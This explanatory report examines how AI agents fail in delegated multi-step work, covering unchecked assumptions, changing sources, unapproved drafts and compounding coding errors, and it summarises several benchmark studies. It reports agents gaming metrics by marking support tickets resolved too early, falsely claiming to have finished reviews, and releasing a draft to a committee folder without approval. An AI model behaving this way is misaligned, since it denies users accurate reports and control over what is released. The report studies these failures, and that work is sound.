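# Unchecked assumptions, changing sources and unapproved drafts in multi-step AI agent work

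## What can go wrong between the instruction and the finished work?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as search, files and code. It takes an instruction, works alone for a while and returns a result, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding and office-work agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction but add that the line is blurred. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex involved at least one external tool, but so did 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

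Delegated work is a task that a person hands to an agent, with discretion over how to do it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call this discretion unavoidable, because people delegate in short, loosely worded instructions ("fix a piece of code") that leave the method open. The agent therefore interprets the request, plans the work and picks the actions. It also decides how to report back, which matters a good deal when the person reads only the report.

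Multi-step work can go wrong in three ways even when the agent is competent and nobody is trying to cheat. The agent may act on an assumption that nobody has examined. The data it relies on may change, or the agent may substitute other data, without anyone telling the user. Other people may also start to rely on a draft before anyone has approved it.

Estimates of how much work people delegate in this way depend on what is counted. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of users on organisational accounts had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, yet Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens (the small units of text a model generates) of all organisational users across Codex and ChatGPT. The share of tokens differs from the share of tasks because, as OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) points out, agents' tasks are longer and so generate more text. The tasks are also growing.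 The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated those durations on a small sample of accounts, and all the Codex figures come from the company that sells it.

Counting people gives a lower number. In *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July, and 20% said AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The question covered all kinds of AI, so the share who delegate to agents specifically is probably smaller.

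### How one instruction becomes many steps

In an invented example, a manager asks an agent to draft a memo on which of two suppliers, A or B, is cheaper. She tells it to use the firm's price database and wants to approve the memo before it goes to the purchasing committee.

The language model inside the agent only reads and produces text. An ordinary program around it gives it the instruction and a list of available tools. When the model requests a tool, such as a database query, the program runs it, adds the result to the text so far and passes the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. For the supplier memo, the agent might open B's quote, query the database for A's price, compare the two figures, write the memo and save the file. Each step uses the results of earlier steps without checking them.

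The agent carries information from one step to the next mostly in this growing text, called the context. It holds the instruction, the model's earlier output and whatever the tools returned. The model itself keeps no other record of its earlier steps. The context has a maximum length, and when a long task fills it, many systems replace the older part with a summary, which the model usually writes. The agent also saves notes or tables in files and opens them again later, by which time a person or another program may have changed them. Some agents have a memory, which is a store of notes that the program loads into later sessions. If one agent passes work to another, the second starts from whatever the first handed over, which may be only a file.

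Archivists and data engineers call the record of where a statement came from its provenance: which source and version it came from, when the agent read it and which step changed it. The loop does not attach this record to each number, so a price from an old file can enter a summary as just "10.00" and then look like any other price.

### What the person who delegated the work sees

The manager gets the memo and a few lines of report, though in principle she could read the log of every step. Johnston and colleagues note that an agent may work alone for minutes or hours while users start other tasks. There are also fewer exchanges in which a person might spot a misunderstanding. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, compared how people produce blog posts and articles with its different products. The requests were similar, but the median conversation in its chat and Cowork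 products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained one human prompt.

Heavy users of agents can hardly read everything afterwards. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all that their agents produce. Anthropic is an extreme case because it is an AI company that has built its work around its own product, but the same problem arises wherever agents write faster than people read. Asking for permission at every step doesn't solve it either. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of such requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company has been replacing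 them with an automated check.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the US, the open answers favoured having AI do large parts of a task while a person keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. It is harder to tell how carefully people review the work. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. This could be because the outputs were good or because respondents did not check them carefully, and the survey does not show which.

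### The three failures in the supplier memo

An assumption is something the agent takes as true or intended although neither the instruction nor a checked source establishes it. Every task involves some. If the manager names no currency, for example, the agent will assume the firm's own and will almost always be right. The problem is an *unchecked assumption*, one that affects the result and that nobody has examined. Bradshaw (2026), in the practitioner's essay *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, compares the agent to a contractor who is given only a goal and does something reasonable that differs from what the client meant. In the supplier memo, B's quote of 11.20 includes 20% VAT (value-added tax), so the net price is 11.20 / 1.20 = 9.33, but the agent assumes that 11.20 is the net price.

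A source is a document, database, web page or tool output that the agent takes facts from. *Source drift* occurs when the source used for the result differs from the one the user intended or the one the agent first read, and nobody tells the user. In the supplier memo, the price database times out, so the agent uses last quarter's export of the same database, which lists A at 10.00 net. Today's price is 9.20 net. Using the export may well have been sensible. If the agent had written at the top of the memo that the database did not respond and that A's price dates from last quarter, the price would still be old, but this would not be source drift, because the manager would know.

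The remaining failure is the use of an *unapproved draft*, which can happen even when every figure in a memo is correct. A draft is work that no authorised person has yet accepted for its intended use. Once such a person accepts it for that use, it becomes a deliverable, which others may rely on. Approval is a person's decision to accept a particular version for a particular use. It is easily confused with release, the act that lets others rely on the work, such as sending, publishing or filing it. The failure occurs when work is released without approval. Here the agent saves the memo in the committee's folder, and another agent, whose job is to assemble the agenda, finds it there and adds it. The manager has not approved the memo, but neither agent's action looks odd on its own.

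The agent compares 10.00 with 11.20 and concludes that A is cheaper by 1.20. The correct figures are 9.20 and 9.33, so A is cheaper by only 0.13. Because the two errors still produce the right recommendation, a reader who already expects A to win will see no reason to look further. But while a 12% gap settles the question for most committees, with a gap of about 1.4% they might prefer to decide on delivery times or ask B for a better offer.

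The errors also make each other harder to fix. Suppose a colleague notices the VAT and corrects B's price to 9.33, but does not know about the old export. The memo now compares 10.00 with 9.33 and wrongly recommends B, so correcting one real mistake has made the conclusion worse. The missing approval makes the other two errors harder to notice, because a committee that finds the memo on its agenda will assume the manager has checked the prices, while the manager assumes the memo is still awaiting her approval.

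### Inability, invention and deception

These failures resemble some better-known ones, and a person who mistakes one for another will reach for the wrong remedy.

Plain inability means that the agent cannot do the task even with all the facts. For example, it might divide 11.20 by 1.20 incorrectly or be unable to read a scanned quote. One can test for inability by supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the agent still fails. The agent in the supplier memo would compute 9.33 without trouble if told that B's quote includes VAT, so its mistake was not one of arithmetic. Mittal and colleagues similarly exclude pure limits of capability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, from their study of delegation. The distinction is not sharp, though, because noticing that a price might include tax is also a skill, and a better model may ask about tax when a weaker one would make an assumption.

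Invented facts, often called hallucinations, have no source. If the agent had made up a price for A after the timeout, that price would have been a hallucination. Both figures in the supplier memo are real. The 11.20 comes from B's quote and the 10.00 from the export. Someone who traces each number to its file will find a match and may approve the memo, even though the agent misread one number and the other is out of date. Unchecked assumptions do resemble invented facts in that both can seem plausible. Bradshaw warns that an agent will fill a gap in what it knows "with something plausible", and someone who sees only the result can't easily tell a plausible reading of a real figure from a correct one.

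Deliberate deception is the hardest to rule out from the result alone. Mittal and colleagues use the category "deceptive optimization" for agents that achieve the appearance of success while missing the purpose. In one user's account, a firm scored an agent on how quickly it resolved support tickets, and the agent marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything was fixed. Mittal and colleagues classify inaccurate accounts of the agent's own actions separately, as misrepresentation. A false completion report, in which an agent says that unfinished work is done, could come from either honest error or deceit, and readers cannot tell which from its wording. Similarly, Bradshaw notes that an agent can write "all figures verified" just as easily whether or not it verified anything. User reports cannot establish what produced the behaviour inside the model either.

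The error in the supplier memo can be explained without any intent to deceive. The agent gains nothing from using the old price and has no reason to hide the mistake. An ordinary log of the task would contain the failed query and the name of the export file. The log would be less reliable if the agent were trying to mislead, so checks that are enough to catch honest errors may fail against deception.

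Researchers usually study unchecked assumptions, source drift and unapproved drafts separately, and no standard name covers all three. The closest is probably "agentic delegation failures", which Mittal and colleagues use for cases where an agent doesn't carry out a task the way the user expected. The term also covers many other problems, from wasted computing time to flattery, but none of its 23 categories is for a source that changed or that the agent replaced. This may be because Mittal and colleagues built their list from users' Reddit posts, and users can't report errors they never notice, such as a price that was last quarter's.

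## Why do agents fill gaps in their instructions instead of asking?

The agent in the supplier memo could have asked the manager whether B's price included VAT, but it guessed. Agents often do this because they sometimes don't notice the gap, and because their training and instructions tend to favour finishing the job. Guessing can still be the right choice, since every question takes some of the time people hoped to save by delegating.

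### What agents make assumptions about

Agents make assumptions about what the user wants. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of incomplete instructions, gives the example "write the summary", which doesn't specify who the summary is for or how long it should be. Agents also make assumptions about what words and units mean. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), an agent that builds a daily sales report has to know which time zone defines a business day. The VAT error is the same kind of assumption, since "price" can mean the price with or without tax.

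Other assumptions concern the state of files and systems. An agent told to use the latest dataset may take the newest file in a folder even though a colleague is still uploading the rest of the data. Finally, agents make assumptions about what they are allowed to do. The agent put the supplier memo in the committee's folder because it had access to that folder and assumed this meant it had permission.

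Researchers have studied permission least. Pu and colleagues sort missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context, with no separate category for permission. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides faulty requests into implicit intent, missing parameters, false presuppositions and ambiguous expressions, and its examples don't include permission. The experiments below therefore mostly concern what the user meant and where the facts are.

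### How a guess turns into a fact

The manager did not say whether to compare prices with or without tax, so the agent has to treat B's 11.20 as either net or gross. Firms often quote each other prices before VAT, so "net" is a likely reading, and the agent can't see a problem from the number alone.

The agent then makes a comparison table with a column headed "net price" and enters 11.20 for B. The number came from the quote, but the agent guessed that it was net, and nothing in the table shows that this was a guess. When the agent writes the memo from the table, it treats 11.20 as the net price. If the quote mentions VAT in a footnote, rereading it might still reveal the mistake, but the agent has no reason to reread it because the table already contains an answer.

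The same happens when an agent writes its guess into a plan ("compare the net prices, 10.00 and 11.20") and then carries out the plan. If it had written "11.20, tax status unknown", the gap would have stayed visible. The practitioner's essay *Before Outputs Become Inputs* follows a similar assumption from a spreadsheet into a memo, a recommendation and eventually a decision.

### How often agents ask

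Researchers usually test this by taking tasks that agents can already do, deleting some of the information and giving the agent a way to ask for it. A second language model is given the deleted details and plays the user.

Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete tasks from three existing test sets: MCP-Atlas, in which agents combine several online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair real software. On MCP-Atlas, they used only tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models could solve with full instructions in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete versions when it had nobody to ask and 78% when it could ask. The missing details lowered its success rate, and asking recovered more than half of the loss.

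Models differ greatly in how often they ask. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its success rate did not rise. The rates also depend on the set-up. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran three of the same models through 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany and found much lower rates than Pu and colleagues did. The table shows the share of attempts in which a model asked at least one question.

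| Test set and study | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues | 97% | 73% | 50% |
| TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues | 81% | 11% | 0% |
| TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues | 52% | 23% | 0% |

The ranking of models by how often they ask is fairly stable, but Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of attempts in one study and 23% in another. The two studies used different tasks from the same set, which may explain some of the difference. A single figure for how often a model asks means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

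In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot. They withheld three to five pieces of information from each of 300 coding and database tasks, and an agent would notice most of these gaps only after starting work. For example, one database question asked about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models, solved 91% of the database tasks with full information but 39% when it had to work out what to ask. Its score on the coding tasks fell from 69% to 9%. On the database tasks, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%.

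These drops probably overstate how badly agents cope with ordinary gaps. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solve by guessing, and an agent fails a task if it misses even one gap. Opus 4.6 found and asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but still failed most of those tasks. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in a typical task about 14% of the time (0.61 to the fourth power), and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to its actual score.

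All the models in these experiments date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more or less often.

### Why they don't ask

An agent can only ask about a gap that it notices. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief and showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of its failures in one category, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

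Some gaps are easier to miss than others. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led to a confident wrong guess, whereas an agent might notice if the detail was deleted. A price with no tax label is like the vague phrase because it looks complete. Agents may also be more likely to guess in coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general engineering practice that they always have a plausible default. None of the four models found more than 37% of the gaps in the coding tasks.

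Many gaps also stay hidden at the start of a task. When Trinh and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 the description of a database task without the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the beginning will therefore miss most of what it needs to know. But some answers are much more useful early on. Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not the agent had asked. On MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded 78% of the time when they learned the true goal a tenth of the way through, 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through, and 40% when they never learned it. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly.

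In Gulati and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Pro, late answers were better than no answer for every type of gap, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. A late question is therefore still worth asking in at least some kinds of work. When the models asked at all, they tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the session and Sonnet 4.5's came at 50%.

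Trinh and colleagues attribute agents' reluctance to ask to how they are trained and tested. Most tests of coding agents come with complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks. To see whether a different reward would help, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets points for desired behaviour. It received 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and got a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new database tasks and 30 new coding tasks, the trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than what to ask about databases. The method requires someone to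 know where the gaps are, which is far easier in artificial tasks than in real work.

The prompt also affects how often an agent asks questions. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), models given shortened versions of 500 software issues asked nothing unless the prompt told them to. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user sitting beside it and waiting to answer, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Access to the user raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and by 16.7 in the second. An agent told not to bother its manager will probably ask fewer questions and do somewhat worse work.

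### When is a question worth asking?

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts the user, it delays the work, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. Many gaps are also harmless. Pu and colleagues call a gap benign if agents reliably fill it correctly, so asking about it helps nobody. How common benign gaps are in everyday work is unknown, because the experiments mostly used gaps that their designers expected to matter.

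It is less clear that users dislike questions themselves. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) watched 24 people use a spreadsheet agent that asked questions before it started. The participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and mostly preferred it to a version that started without asking. But they were taking part in a study and had nothing else to do, whereas a manager might be supervising several agents between meetings.

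On the other side, a wrong guess can cost far more than a question, particularly when the result looks finished. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent weigh the expected gain from an answer against the burden on the user. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that B's price includes VAT. Sorting out a wrong memo would take the people involved 120 minutes, and answering a question would take the manager 3. Guessing would lose 0.10 × 120 = 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. The chance that B's price is in a foreign currency might be 0.1%, in which case guessing would lose 0.12 minutes on average and the agent should carry on without asking. With these figures, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above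 3 / 120, or 2.5%. The calculation assumes that the manager knows the answer and that nobody would otherwise catch the mistake.

The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates the chance of error. Suppose the agent puts it at 1% when it is really 10%. It calculates an expected loss of 1.2 minutes, less than the 3 minutes a question takes, so it doesn't ask. Over 100 such memos, guessing loses 1,200 minutes, whereas asking would have taken 300. The opposite error wastes less time. An agent that puts the chance at 10% when it is really 1% spends 300 minutes of the manager's time to prevent 120 minutes of trouble. An unnecessary question wastes no more than the time it takes, so an agent with unreliable estimates should lean towards asking, at least where a mistake would waste much more.

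If the agent doesn't notice the gap, it makes no estimate and the rule never applies. One remedy is to add conditions that don't depend on the agent's confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent turns to a person if its chance of success is too low, before any irreversible action, and whenever the cost exceeds a set budget. This rule would protect the firm against an agent that confidently orders from the wrong supplier. It would not have caught the VAT error when it arose, because reading a quote is free and changes nothing. A narrow standing instruction, such as "state whether each price includes tax", would have been more likely to catch it.

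The agent can also look for the answer itself, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues work this out with Bayes' rule. Say there is a 50% chance that the answer is somewhere in the firm's records, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records. Sometimes only the user knows the answer. Researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University found that repeated searching on ambiguous queries often did worse than guessing, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*.

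An agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other things to do can be better off asking sooner, because the user can reply while it does them. The supplier agent could send its question about VAT and then look up A's price. They also show that when several agents share one person, each question delays the others, so an agent cannot decide well when to ask by looking only at its own task. In their simulations, a method that took these delays into account cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know the odds of finding something by searching, which real agents would have to estimate.

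### Proceeding with a list of assumptions

An agent can also carry on and tell the user what it has assumed. This takes less of the user's time than a question, but it only works if she reads the list and recognises the wrong item. Suppose the manager in the VAT case takes half a minute to read the list. Ignoring the time to fix the memo, listing assumptions then beats asking only if she catches the wrong one at least 79% of the time, since 0.5 + 12 × (1 − 0.79) is about 3 minutes.

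No study here measures that rate directly. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the agent made an assumption wherever it still needed an answer the user had not given, and included it in a short plan for the user to review. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed anything in the first plan. The others may have read it and agreed, or they may have skipped it. The finished spreadsheets could not show which, because tasks such as making a personal budget or choosing a film have no single right answer.

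Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, used questions that did have right answers. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged whether an agent's results were correct, and half of the results were wrong. Sometimes they saw only the ordinary log of the agent's steps. At other times they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the list and 271 without it. They judged 77% of results correctly with the list and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. When they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident in it with the list (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6).

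One participant explained a verdict by saying, "The assumptions make sense to me as well." But wrong assumptions usually make sense too, or the agent would not have made them. The new interface also put green ticks beside requirements that the agent believed it had met, so the ticks, rather than the lists, may have raised confidence.

A single question with a default may be easier to notice than an item in a list. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes this for cases such as when a customer with two active orders asks to cancel one. The agent offers a choice of answers and says which it will use if nobody replies in time. For the memo, it could write, "Does B's 11.20 include VAT? I will assume it doesn't unless you reply by noon." If the manager is in a meeting until one, the agent still guesses, but she can see later what it guessed. The paper doesn't test how often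 people reply.

Lists and defaults cover only the assumptions that the agent recognises as assumptions. The agent's list might well have left out the VAT reading, because the agent simply took 11.20 to be B's price.

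## What happens when later steps build on an unchecked mistake?

Once the agent in the supplier memo enters 11.20 as B's net price, it can do everything else correctly and still produce a wrong memo. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data analyses, classes this as a cascade error, in which an otherwise reasonable step gives a wrong answer because it uses an earlier wrong result.

The damage from such mistakes is hard to measure in office work, because nobody knows which steps were wrong. It is easier to measure in programming, where tests (small programs that run part of the software and check the outcome) can show whether each step was right. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents long series of requests and never told them whether their work was right.

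### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A project's history shows which changes the developers made, in what order, and which tests they added, and each chain follows these real changes. Language models wrote the text of each request from the developers' tests, and models from three companies checked that an engineer could learn from it everything the tests require. The developers' own code passes every test at every point, so every chain can be completed.

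The agent reads a request, changes the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits its work when it considers the request done. A separate program then runs the developers' tests, which the agent never sees. The next request starts a new conversation whether or not those tests pass. The agent has no memory of its earlier work and can rely only on the code and the record of changes.

A *silent miss* is a submission that the agent reports as complete but that fails the tests for its own request, which are hidden from the agent. A submission can also cause a regression, which means it breaks something that worked before.

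On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. A chain counted as completed if the project passed every hidden test after the twentieth request. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 53%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 39%. The average fell to 39% on a stricter measure, which requires the agent to get every request right at the time and never break anything along the way. The difference comes from chains where something went wrong and work on a later request happened to fix it.

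### Why the same agents score 95%, 66–84% and 51%

Cuadron and Gupta also report that agents complete 95% of requests given one at a time, on code in which all the earlier work is correct. Inside the unattended chains, agents complete between 66% and 84% of requests, depending on the model.

Much of the gap between these two rates arises because the grading program counts a request in a chain as completed only if the tests for earlier requests also pass. If an agent gets request 4 wrong and then carries out requests 5 to 10 perfectly without fixing the mistake, requests 4 to 10 all count as incomplete, although the agent made only one mistake.

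In the detailed results, of every 100 requests in the chains, 73 left the project with all the relevant tests passing, 18 left an old fault in place but added no new one, and about 9 caused a new failure. So even when left alone, the agents did what the request asked without breaking anything else about 91% of the time. The 66% to 84% figure describes the condition of the project after a request rather than the quality of the work on that request.

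### How small error rates compound

A high success rate per step gives a much lower rate for a whole chain, even if mistakes have no effect on each other. If each step fails independently with a probability of 4.6%, the chance that all twenty succeed is

0.954^20 ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

With the same error rate, a chain of 100 steps would succeed less than 1% of the time. An agent would need an error rate of about 0.5% per step to complete 20 steps without a mistake 90% of the time.

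Agents in the chains made their first mistake at an average rate of roughly 4.6%, and this rate rose little from the beginning of a chain to the end, so the calculation reproduces the strict result of 39%. The fall from 95% on single requests to 39% on chains is therefore no evidence that one mistake leads to another, because it would happen even without that effect. The strict measure could not reveal the effect anyway, because a chain fails at its first mistake regardless of what happens afterwards.

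Failures were not independent, because agents caused new ones more often when an earlier fault was still there. They caused a new failure in 6.6% of requests when the project passed all earlier tests, and in 15.8% when an earlier fault remained. If an agent makes a mistake in request 5 and nobody repairs it, we would expect about 2.4 more failures in the remaining fifteen requests (15 × 0.158), compared with about one at the lower rate (15 × 0.066).

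*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains a simple formula for this kind of compounding. If the first step fails with probability q, and each earlier failure adds c to the chance that a later step fails, then step t fails with a probability of about

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1).

With q at 4.6% and c at 9 percentage points (the difference between the two rates above), the chance of failure reaches about 24% by the twentieth step. If c is zero, it stays at 4.6%. The formula probably overstates the effect in the BOBA chains because it assumes that nobody ever repairs a mistake. Its originators also didn't fit it to data. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet predict which.

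The comparison between 6.6% and 15.8% is also not quite fair, because some chains are harder than others and a project that already contains a mistake is more likely to belong to a hard chain. On the first attempt, all ten models failed to complete 44 of the 280 chains, and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one chain of each kind. When two models failed in the same chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. Measuring how an unnoticed mistake affects later work therefore requires holding the difficulty of the requests constant.

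### Bad code or unnoticed mistakes?

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents do worse in chains because they write code that works but is untidy and hard to extend. They gave models the same request on two versions of a project, both of which passed all the tests so far. The project's developers had written one version, and the model itself had written the other, retrying each request until it passed. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average only 1 percentage point lower on the model's own code. The largest gap was 3.6 points, and some models did slightly better on their own code.

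Working code written by an agent therefore seems nearly as good to build on as a developer's. But the comparison leaves out 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, because the model never produced enough working code there to build on. Those are presumably the harder projects, where the model's code might also be worse.

Cuadron and Gupta then returned to points where a model had just made an unnoticed mistake, or silent miss, and let it continue with the next request. They counted only failures of that request's own tests. Five models failed 27% of these requests on average, compared with 9% after work that had passed. The requests that followed a miss were harder than usual, so three of the models also attempted the same requests on the developers' code. The table shows how often each model failed the next request.

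| Model | After its own verified work | Same requests as after a miss, on developers' code | After a silent miss | After a repaired miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 21.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 13.5% | 28.5% | 5.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 25.0% | 3.4% |

With the requests held constant, an unnoticed mistake raised the failure rate by 9 percentage points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The result for Fable 5 could be due to chance. For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, harder requests explain much of the difference in failure rate between verified work and work with an unnoticed mistake, but overall the mistake itself also raises the rate considerably.

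Fable 5 failed more often when a project contained more open faults. It failed 8% of requests with no open faults, 13% with one, 36% with two and 66% with four. The extra faults may not have caused the whole increase, because projects with four open faults are mostly hard projects late in a chain.

A mistake could harm later work through the fault it leaves in the code or the record it leaves in the conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) mainly examines the second and finds that models make more errors when the conversation contains their own earlier errors. Its manual analysis of failed runs found a similar pattern in roughly 20% of failures on a set of research questions, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in a text-based household game. In the BOBA experiments, the fault in the code seems to matter more. When Cuadron and Gupta gave models the same broken code in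 a new conversation, the models' failure rate changed by between −1 and +4 percentage points, so removing the record of the mistake did not help.

### How a mistake gets past the agent's own tests

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. But submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, so passing the agent's own tests was a very weak predictor of passing the hidden ones.

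Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to agents testing what they wrote rather than what they were asked to write. If an agent misunderstands a request, its code and its test will contain the same misunderstanding. In the supplier memo, an agent that checked its subtraction would again find that 11.20 minus 10.00 is 1.20.

Agents also broke their own earlier work. About 44% of first mistakes involved a regression, and in 85% of those the agent broke something it had added in an earlier request. In one chain, request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer can attach to a function to turn it into a command. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 added them correctly. Request 9 was to make the decorators work in combination, and it did not mention using one alone. The agent searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve and saw that the decorators came from the latest change. It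 concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote them. Combinations now worked, but two of the decorators no longer did anything when used alone. The agent reported that its work was complete, and the fault stayed in the project for the remaining eleven requests.

This was a plausible but unchecked assumption about what the user still wanted. Half of all graded attempts at request 9 failed. Cuadron and Gupta chose the example because it is clear, so it may not be typical.

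The agent could have noticed some of the other misses. In at least 43 of 300 misses that Cuadron and Gupta sampled, a test that failed in the hidden check had also been failing when it last appeared in the agent's own test output. In one case they traced, Fable 5 did react to failing tests, but the tests were out of date, and making them pass broke two earlier requests.

Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point, about three quarters were still failing at the end of the chain. The 27% that passed again usually did so within one or two requests.

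An agent may also falsely report that a task is complete when it has not done all the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user. When an agent claimed more than it had done, it missed deliberately planted defects almost twice as often as when it opened every file. A user could discover the false claim by comparing the report with the log, but with a silent miss, the log may show a full set of passing tests.

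### Can a second model find the mistake?

An obvious remedy is to have another agent review each piece of work. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of code. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The code's author was hidden from the reviewer, which could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

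The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong pieces. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code.

Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer. It rejected about 23% of the wrong submissions and 8% of the correct ones. At the error rate in the chains, 86 of every 1,000 submissions would be wrong. Opus 5.5 would reject about 20 of those and let the other 66 through, and it would also reject about 70 correct submissions. Less than a quarter of its rejections would be justified.

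These wrong pieces had already passed their author's own checks, which makes them harder to recognise than ordinary bugs. A second model helped little here, even though the mistakes that remain after an agent has tested its work are the ones a user would want a reviewer to catch. The result doesn't show that models can't review code in general.

### What the words "verification failed" achieve

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much an agent can repair if it learns that something is wrong. If a hidden test was failing after a request, they sent the agent the request again with a message that external verification had failed, but didn't say what was wrong. The agent had one chance to repair the work before moving on.

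With this message, models completed an average of 59% of chains, up from 51%. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 gained 22 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 gained 1. For three of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the gain could be due to chance. Successful repairs also seem to protect later work. In the table above, models failed the next request about as rarely after a repaired miss as after verified work. This comparison may overstate the benefit of repairs, however, because easy mistakes are more likely to be repaired.

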